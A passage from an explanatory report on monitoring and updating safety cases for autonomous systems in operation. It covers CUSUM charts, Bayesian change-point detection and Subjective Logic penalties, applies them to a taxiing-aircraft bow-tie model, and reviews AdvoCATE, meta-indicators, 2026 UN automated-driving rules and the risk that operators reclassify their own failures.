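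Statisticians judge such a chart by its average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, and its average detection delay. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 3,400 demands if the barrier still fails on 1% of demands. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the alarm comes after 87 demands on average. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

A chart that tests each result separately can miss small, lasting changes. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares a Shewhart chart, which reacts only to single large deviations, with an adaptive CUSUM, which accumulates deviations over successive observations. Both were applied to an escalator's fault-free running times and repair times. The CUSUM gave a clear alarm by the sixteenth observation, at a limit strict enough to average one false alarm in about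 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart gave no alarm, even at a limit loose enough to average one false alarm in 50.

The CUSUM calculation requires the analyst to name q₀ and q₁. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with confidence limits. They calculate an upper limit U on a model's error rate in testing and a lower limit L on its error rate in operation, which they recalculate as results arrive. The alarm sounds when

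L > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. Changes that leave the error rate within this tolerance, such as a new mix of images that the model handles equally well, are supposed to pass without an alarm. The lower limit is valid at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level such as 5%. The guarantee holds even if the operating data keep changing, although the results must be independent.

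This protection can hide real drift when there were few tests. Perception failover failed 8 of 32 tests, and an exact binomial calculation puts the 97.5% upper limit on its failure probability at 43%. If the barrier's failure rate then rose from 25% to 40%, it would still be below that limit, so the chance of an alarm would be at most 2.5%, however many demands the operator recorded.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit. An operator could compare L with the failure probability of 0.25 in the safety case and ignore the uncertainty in the tests. This checks whether the barrier meets its approved figure, which the operator has to show anyway. It can't establish that the barrier has become worse, because the failure probability may have been above 0.25 from the start.

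Their running estimate covers all data since monitoring began, so a long good record could hide a late change, as it can in an ordinary posterior. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests detects a change.

All these tests require a record of which results were failures. Where there is no such record, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model's estimate of the error instead. Its limit on false alarms holds only if the second model wrongly flags good results no more often in operation than it did on the original data. Bad weather could easily affect both models, so an independent measurement of position would be much better evidence for the taxiing aircraft.

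### Bayesian change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability that a change has occurred and when. They treat the run length r, the number of observations since the last change, as an unknown quantity. Each new result updates the probability of every possible run length in four steps:

1. For each r, calculate π(r), the probability of the new result, from a prior updated with only the last r results.
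2. Multiply the current probability of r by π(r)(1 − H). This is the weight for no change, which makes the run one result longer.
3. Multiply the current probability of each r by π(r)H and add up the products. The sum is the weight for a run length of zero, meaning that a change has just occurred.
4. Divide all the weights by their total.

H is the probability of a change at each step. If changes are equally likely at any time and come once in 1,000 demands on average, H is 0.001. Step 1 is the usual beta update for a barrier, and can be the gamma update for accident counts. Adams and MacKay applied the gamma update to coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962 that each killed ten or more men.

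Fearnhead and Liu developed the same kind of calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). The number of possible run lengths grows with every result, but Adams and MacKay point out that software can discard the very improbable ones.

Unlike a CUSUM chart, this method gives the analyst an estimate of the current failure rate along with the alarm. It automatically gives old data much less weight when a recent change is probable, and otherwise uses the whole record. However, it requires an extra assumption about what failure rates to expect after a change.

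The result can depend on what the analyst assumes about the failure rate after a change. One example is a record of 990 successes in 1,000 demands followed by 95 in 100. For simplicity, the analyst allows only one possible change, just before the last 100 demands, and gives it a prior probability of 10%. If every new failure rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally credible, the probability of a change rises only to 15%. This flat prior puts most of its weight on rates far above 5%, so it predicts five failures in 100 only slightly better than the old record does. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, whose mean is 5%, the probability of a change rises to 55%.

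The method also assumes abrupt changes. This suits a software update, for which the operator usually knows the date and can compare the counts before and after. Practical drift is more likely to consist of many small relaxations that nobody records. A CUSUM chart can accumulate evidence of these without dating each one, though on average it will take longer to detect them than a single large change.

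### An immediate penalty for violations

Herd and Heinemann instead lower confidence as soon as any indicator is violated. Their example is the traffic cone detector, which they ran in a driving simulator. The monitor counts a video frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

The monitor collects ten frames at a time, without overlap, and turns each group into a Subjective Logic opinion, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to 1. With three violations in ten frames and the usual prior weight of 2, belief is 7/12, disbelief is 3/12 and uncertainty is 2/12.

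The update first adds the new evidence to the existing opinion about the detector by cumulative fusion, which is equivalent to adding counts. It then applies the penalty by moving part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the new window, without changing the uncertainty. The penalty operator comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which numerically expresses defeaters, the reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument.

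In the simulation, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, and both belief and uncertainty ended lower than they started. In another scenario, without violations, belief grew gradually. A short night-time drive left some uncertainty because it produced too little evidence. These runs confirm that the rule behaves as intended. Herd and Heinemann did not measure how often the rule would raise a false alarm when the detector had not changed, or how much sooner than a CUSUM chart it would detect that the detector had become worse.

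The detector's test record gives an expected success rate of 0.956, and an ordinary update with seven successes and three failures lowers it only to 0.955. On the simplest reading of the penalty, the share of belief that becomes disbelief equals the window's disbelief. That share is a quarter here, so the expected success rate would fall to 0.72.

With such a large test record, the expected value would return to 0.95 only after about 11,500 frames without a violation. The uncertainty that Herd and Heinemann add to the test result would speed up this recovery, because it gives new evidence more weight.

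A low, steady rate of violations can push belief far below the share of frames that meet the limit. Suppose one frame in 20 is a violation and the detector never changes. After 1,000 frames, the ordinary estimate would be 0.954. The penalty, in the same form, would remove a twelfth of the belief in every second window, and the clean windows would restore very little. Belief would fall below 10%, although 95% of frames met the limit. A value that low makes sense as a warning that violations keep happening, but not as the probability that the detector works.

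Denney and Pai's risk model needs that probability. If an analyst entered the penalised value as a barrier's integrity, the calculated accident risk would jump after a single bad window, and nobody could check the result against a count. It seems best to use the penalised value to trigger an investigation and the ordinary posterior to calculate risk.

Herd and Heinemann also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations, so that the system does not switch back and forth. Waiting would prevent some false alarms, but it would lose some of the speed that justified the penalty.

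The example also combines two kinds of count, cones in the test record and frames in the operating record. A frame with nine cones, four of them missed, counts as one success. A detector that missed four of every nine cones could therefore keep recording successes, which would raise confidence in a claim that depends on finding 96% of cones. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, which repeats the mistake of treating every taxi operation as a demand, and a long drive on an empty road would make the error worse. Using the same unit in both records, either cones or frames with at least one cone, would fix this.

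### A weaker barrier or a harsher environment

Separate updates for obscured markings (E2) and perception failover (B4) can show whether the environment or the barrier has changed, which even a reliable alarm does not show.

At the baseline, 1,000 taxi operations should produce about 50 cases of obscured markings and 12 or 13 failures of perception failover. Two records in the table show the failover failures doubled to 25. The table uses Denney and Pai's priors and the baseline values inferred from their results.

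| Cause | Cases of obscured markings | Failures of B4 | Estimated probability of E2 | Estimated integrity of B4 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings have worn away | 100 | 25 | 0.092 | 0.75 | 1.78 |
| Staff relaxed the barrier | 50 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

An indicator that counts failures per taxi operation would give the same reading in both cases. The separate estimates point to the paint in the first case and to the barrier in the second. If the recorded rates are the true rates, the overrun risk in both cases is 1.94 times the baseline. The calculated ratios differ because B4's prior has more weight relative to its 50 new demands than E2's prior has relative to its 1,000 new operations.

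The separation is less clear when the environment also makes the barrier's task harder. A perception failover that copes well with markings under a thin layer of dust may fail on faint markings in heavy rain. If rain becomes more common, the measured integrity of B4 falls even though nobody has changed the setting. An analyst who updated E2 and B4 separately would still attribute the fall to a change in the barrier.

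Hospitals face the same problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients may have more deaths without being less skilled. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which replaces the single acceptable failure probability q₀ with one for each patient, estimated from the patient's characteristics. An aircraft operator could estimate q₀ for each demand from the rain, the light and the condition of the paint.

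Suppose the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of failure. A failure adds 0.60 to the score in easy conditions, where q₀ is 10%, but only 0.29 in hard conditions, where q₀ is 50%. A success subtracts 0.10 in easy conditions and 0.41 in hard ones. A rainy month therefore no longer raises an alarm by itself, provided the estimates of q₀ for rain are right. Those estimates should come from data recorded before anyone relaxed the barrier. Otherwise the chart's baseline will include the effect of the looser setting.

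Where recordings exist, the operator can also replay the same approaches with the original disengagement setting. If the original setting would have failed just as often, the conditions have probably become harder. If it would have disengaged the network in time, the relaxed setting caused the failures. Aircraft that still use the original setting on the same runway allow a similar comparison without a replay, because the paint and weather are the same.

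## What should change when the revised risk rises?

When the calculated accident risk rises, an operator can stop, repair the system or accept the higher risk. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues base the choice on which estimates have worsened and whether the accident risk is still below the target level of safety.

| What has worsened | Accident risk has risen but is below the target | Accident risk has risen above the target |
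|---|---|---|
| Neither events nor barriers | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe: stop operating |
| Events and barriers | Improve the barriers until the risk is back at its earlier level, or accept the risk | The design is probably unsafe: stop, reassess the risk, and add protections or redesign |
| Some barriers only | Improve the weak barriers and reallocate the safety targets, holding the good barriers at their current integrity | The same |
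| Events only | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | The design is probably unsafe: reassess the risk, and add protections or redesign |

If nothing has worsened and the accident risk is steady or lower, the counts support the original assessment, and the design may be more conservative than necessary.

A risk calculated from events and barriers can't rise unless one of them gets worse, so the top row applies only when accidents themselves are more frequent than the model predicts. The diagram then probably lacks a cause, and repairing the known barriers may not help.

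Denney and colleagues don't mention stopping when only the events have worsened. There is no obvious reason to treat this case differently, since an overrun caused by faded paint is just as harmful. An operator whose risk has risen above the target should probably stop in this case too, though perhaps only in the conditions that caused the rise.

### Applying the rules to the taxiing aircraft

In the first taxiing outcome, obscured markings have become more frequent and perception failover less reliable, which raises the overrun risk by 49%. Denney and Pai assume that the risk still meets its target, so the operator may repair the barriers or accept the rise. In the second outcome, emergency braking has worsened too, the risk is 15 times the baseline and above the target, and the operator should stop. (Against the numerical limit for these conditions, even the baseline would fail.)

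The rules also call for working out how much improvement is needed. With the baseline values inferred from the published results, any one of these changes would bring the first outcome back to the original risk:

| Quantity to improve | Current estimate | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.714 | 0.81 |
| Failure probability of emergency braking | 1 in 250 | 1 in 373 |
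| Share of operations with obscured markings | 6.7% | 4.4% |

Restoring the original disengagement setting would not be enough, because it would return perception failover only to about 0.75, and the barrier would have to perform better than it did at approval. Better brakes would be enough, but the operator would need about 1,100 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the brakes had reached the required level. Repainting the centreline is probably the easiest repair to check, since a few hundred operations would show whether obscured markings had become less common.

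The second outcome may need only a short stop. The brakes got worse because staff applied them later, so going back to the approved setting should remove most of the increase in risk at once. Redesign would be necessary only if the risk stayed above the target after staff restored every approved setting.

Denney and colleagues compare a single estimate with the target and don't say how certain the operator should be before acting. An unchanged barrier can fail more often than usual by chance, so an operator who grounded the fleet after every high estimate would ground it too often. But waiting for near certainty would expose people to the higher risk. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for an easy, reversible step, such as restoring a setting or taxiing more slowly, than for a redesign.

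### A higher risk that still meets its target

The hardest decision is what to do about a risk that has risen but is still acceptable. The argument for accepting the increase is that the target already defines how much risk is tolerable, so an operator whose system does better than its target can reasonably use some of the margin to clear runways faster. Denney and Pai want their framework to identify barriers that operators can justifiably relax.

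But practical drift consists of such decisions. Suppose the approved risk is a tenth of the target, and the operator repeatedly accepts rises of 49%. After five rises, the risk is about 7.3 times its approved level and still below the target, but the sixth takes it past the target. If managers compare each rise only with the level before it, the sixth decision looks no different from the first. They should therefore also compare every proposed change with the original baseline.

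Denney and Pai's definition of dynamic assurance also sets a stricter standard than the 2023 rules. They define it as continued, justified confidence that the system operates at a risk level consistent with its approved baseline. By that definition, a 49% rise needs a response even if the risk is still far from the target. They point out that acceptable risk and approved risk can differ. An operator who lets risk rise from the approved level to the acceptable limit is no longer running quite the system that the regulator approved.

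Under many safety regimes, operators are also expected to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, which Denney and colleagues list among the principles that should guide updates to the safety case. Under that principle, an operator that meets the target should still make a cheap repair that would lower the risk. Accepting the first taxiing outcome would require an argument that the faster traffic is worth the extra risk, and someone other than the manager responsible for the traffic should approve it.

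One part of the 2023 method makes it more likely that a higher risk will be accepted without anyone noticing. After a bad period, analysts revise the probability of failure and use the new value to set the next limit. Perception failover starts with a failure probability of 0.25, so the limit for 100 demands is 25 failures. If 40 demands fail, the estimate becomes 48/132, or 0.364, and the limit for the next 100 rises to 36. If the barrier keeps failing at the same rate, the limit rises towards 40 and the worse performance starts to count as normal. An operator can avoid this by keeping the original limit until someone has explicitly accepted the higher risk.

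### Keeping the argument in step with the measurements

Any of these decisions can leave the written safety case out of date. To prevent this, Denney and Pai give the argument the same structure as the bow tie, starting from the consequence and working back to the causes. The top claim is that the risk of a runway overrun is acceptable. It rests on claims that the events leading to an overrun are under control, and these rest on claims that each barrier works and that each initiating event is as rare as stated. Denney and Pai link the claims about barriers and events to indicators, leaving no such claim or indicator unlinked.

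They then sketch a formal test of this match. They call the full set of connected indicators, metrics and measures a safety measurement basis. Let F be a procedure that takes an argument and extracts its measurement basis, and let G be one that takes a measurement basis and builds a skeleton argument around it. The two conditions are

F;G ≤ I

G;F = I

where the semicolon means that the procedure on the left comes first, and I is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The symbol ≤ orders arguments by refinement, so a more detailed argument ranks above the skeleton that it fills in.

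The condition F;G ≤ I means that if we extract the indicators from an argument and build a skeleton from them, the skeleton must contain nothing that the original argument lacks. An argument would fail this condition if it had an indicator for perception failover but never explained how perception failover helps prevent an overrun. The original may contain reasoning that the skeleton lacks, such as why the flight tests were realistic.

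Under G;F = I, building a skeleton from a set of indicators and then extracting the indicators from it must return the same set. Denney and Pai say this ensures that the measurement basis covers every measurable part of the argument. But the equation applies only to skeletons that G builds. In an argument written by an engineer, every numerical claim will have an indicator only if F finds every such claim, and Denney and Pai do not specify the details of F.

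Their notion of consistency also excludes changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier. Yet the 2023 rules call for new protections or a redesign once the risk exceeds its target. The formal match therefore helps with revised numbers and new indicators, but engineers still have to rework the argument by hand after the most serious findings.

### What AdvoCATE did in 2024 and afterwards

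In 2024, AdvoCATE could import live data from simulations and external sensors, compute indicators over many missions, and link each indicator to an event, a barrier or a claim. A table showed in green or red whether each indicator met its threshold. A dashboard ranked hazards by risk and barriers by integrity.

The 2023 slides also describe colouring the argument. A claim turns green only if all its subclaims are green. Under a strict rule, one red subclaim turns the claim red. A permissive rule also requires that no subclaim is green. As written, the permissive rule gives no colour to a claim with one red and one green subclaim. The first taxiing outcome would be such a case, with perception failover below its limit and emergency braking unchanged.

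Much of the process for turning measurements into decisions was still missing. Denney and Pai had yet to connect trends to the rest of the method, develop procedures for allocating targets and choosing indicators, or work out which changes a tool could make automatically and which should become tasks for people. They also said that practical use would require fitting the framework into aviation organisations' existing safety management systems.

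Later accounts show a tool in use, but not a trial of the full method. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) includes generating update and review tasks in its approach. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a set of undated closing slides from a NASA project, mentions the dashboard and the extension of AdvoCATE to safety cases in operation. Brat describes the tool as open source and available through Denney. The slides list Boeing, the FAA and British universities among its users, but don't specify which of them used the operational features.

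*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA Ames, 2024) proposes a related system for remotely operated craft. The system would connect the safety case to the software that operators already use to monitor a mission. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of safety cases that change in operation were still scarce at the end of 2025.

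### Arguing that the indicators are good enough

A table of green indicators is reassuring only if they would turn red in time. Ratiu and colleagues treat this as a claim that needs its own argument, showing that the chosen indicators are sufficient, that the company collects and analyses violations, and that suitable responses follow.

Engineers argue that the indicators suffice because lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss, leading ones give enough warning to act, and together they cover all the important parts of the safety case. A large case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator, so gaps are likely. Denney and Pai propose matching conditions that are easier to meet because they concern the measurable claims about barriers and events.

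The company needs reliable ways to record and transmit data, and people who are clearly responsible for finding the root cause of each violation. When a lagging indicator is breached, the company should also revise the risk for the corresponding claim, and it could do this with a Bayesian update.

The response to a higher risk can change the safety case, how the fleet operates, or the system itself. Operating changes range from lowering speeds and maintaining vehicles more often to excluding certain areas or grounding every vehicle. Ratiu and colleagues make the deadline for responding depend on fleet size as well as the increase in risk, because a large fleet accumulates exposure faster. This makes sense because at 1,000 taxi operations a day, a two-week investigation exposes 14,000 operations to the problem, compared with 140 at ten a day.

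They then write 11 challenge claims about how the argument could be wrong, such as that no set of indicators can cover an open and changing environment, and propose eight monitors to look for evidence of them. They call these monitors meta-SPIs because each one is a safety performance indicator about the use of other indicators.

| What the monitor detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs without a breach of any lower-level indicator | The indicators gave no early warning |
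| A higher-level indicator is breached, but no lower-level one | More lower-level indicators are needed |
| The same violation recurs before analysts finish with the previous one | The team is overloaded and needs immediate contingency measures |
| Analysts find no conclusive cause | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Violations continue, but correlations and extra data explain nothing | Neither the changes in the system nor the weaknesses in the indicators are understood |
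| The same violation recurs after a response | The response did not work |
| Revised indicators still fail to predict higher-level violations | More surprises are likely in that part of the case |
| Violations continue under restricted operation | Tighter restrictions are needed, possibly grounding |

On the taxiing aircraft, the second monitor would trigger if the aircraft exceeded its offset too often while every barrier indicator stayed within bounds. This makes it more useful than the first, which can't detect anything until a loss occurs. Ratiu and colleagues present the set as incomplete and leave its validation to future work. The set also provides no scale for the response, but the risk ratio could supply one. A violation that raises the calculated overrun risk tenfold should get more of the analysts' time than one that raises it by 2%.

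In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (2025), Laxman, Jiby and colleagues use such challenges earlier, to choose the indicators. They look for uncertainties and possible objections in the safety case, then define indicators that would show whether an objection has come true.

### Reopening claims when a monitor finds a problem

A breached indicator may also undermine evidence elsewhere in the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that connect each claim to its monitor, its logs and the model behind its evidence. Some monitors check assumptions, such as those about sensor data. Others track confidence in a claim and reopen the claim if confidence falls below a set level, such as 0.95.

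After a software update or repeated alerts, engineers would collect the logs and reopened claims and classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would then use each claim's importance and the estimated cost of new evidence for it to decide what to redo first, and whether to use proof, simulation or manual review.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their example robot patrols a nuclear store and slows down or halts if radiation rises. A program called PRISM uses a model of the system's possible states to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties to check, a plug-in reruns PRISM and writes a new argument in AdvoCATE's format. Engineers still add the monitoring labels by hand, and the monitors are left for future work.

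This approach traces which claims need new evidence, whereas Denney and Pai's approach estimates the change in accident risk. The two could be combined by using operational counts to revise the probability of a navigation error in the PRISM model. The operator would then have to start a new run, because the plug-in, as described, reacts to changes in the list of properties.

### Legal duties and standards in late 2026

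In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, monitor the driving system's performance on the road, report the results, and fit vehicles with a safety data recorder. They must also submit a safety case and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes an earlier draft.

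The rules come as two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles, including cars, buses and lorries. A Global Technical Regulation gives countries a framework for their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a safety case and monitoring after deployment among the framework's requirements.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notification gives countries six months to object. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, so that period can't end before late January 2027. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

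None of these descriptions mentions Bayesian updating, which fits the general approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the technical regulation sets no single performance measure. A manufacturer could therefore use Bayes' rule in its safety case but would have to justify the choice itself.

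UL 4600 is more specific about indicators. Ratiu and colleagues list clauses that require companies to include indicators in the safety case, collect violations, use them to improve the product, record which configuration produced the data, and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. The closest these clauses come to revising a probability is a strong recommendation to compare the risk predicted from leading metrics with what lagging metrics later show, and to recalibrate the leading metrics, though none of the clauses mentions Bayes' rule.

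In aviation, the FAA defines a safety management system as an organisation-wide approach to managing risk and assuring that controls work. The definition, quoted by Denney and colleagues, requires systematic procedures but no particular formula. Brat reports that NASA staff have also worked with the FAA and a committee of the standards body SAE on guidelines for autonomous systems. Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published principles for AI that Abeywickrama and colleagues read as favouring assurance throughout a system's life. The clearest legal requirement for Bayesian updating is still the Swiss one that applies at Leibstadt, which covers the failure rates of ordinary nuclear components.

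### When operators count their own failures

An operator may lose its approval because of failures that its own staff define, count and report. It can lower the calculated risk without inventing data, by changing what counts as a failure. In the earlier example, staff relax the limit for perception failover, which then fails on 25 of 50 demands in 1,000 taxi operations, and the risk ratio rises to 1.57. Suppose 12 of those 25 failures breach the original limit but meet the relaxed one. If analysts count those 12 as successes, the ratio is only 1.02.

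Denney and Pai's rule against changing the metric would prevent this, but only if someone has written down the original definition precisely. Their own paper leaves the definition of a failed disengagement open. A regulator could make the definition part of the approval, so that the operator would need consent to change it. The European Commission's proposals of October 2026 for automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, are a step towards this. They would define reportable occurrences by objective, measurable criteria, add leading safety indicators, and divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. That division matters if one company designs a barrier and another decides how to use it.

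An outside auditor with access to the vehicle's recorder can also help by recounting a sample of demands and failures, including cases that the operator classed as successes. Herd and Heinemann suggest that regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries and an audit trail to live data, so that they can review how the operator handled violations and justified its decisions. The summaries should include demands as well as failures.

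The operator can also check the model by comparing counts at different places in the bow tie. If perception failover actually fails on half its demands, the model predicts about 31 exceeded offsets in 4,000 taxi operations. At the reported rate of 13 failures in 50 demands, it predicts about 17. If 17 were the correct expected count, 31 or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so a count that high would point to the reclassified failures or some other error in the model. The operator would have to keep counting how often the original offset is exceeded, using an independent measurement of position.

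Strict reporting can also discourage operators from looking for failures. A company that installs a better monitor will find more failures, and its calculated risk may rise even though the aircraft is no more dangerous. If a regulator responds by grounding that company first, others will learn to keep their old monitors. The Commission proposes keeping the monitoring reports confidential, which may make companies more willing to report problems. But confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking the counts, so the regulator would need the staff and the raw data to check them itself.
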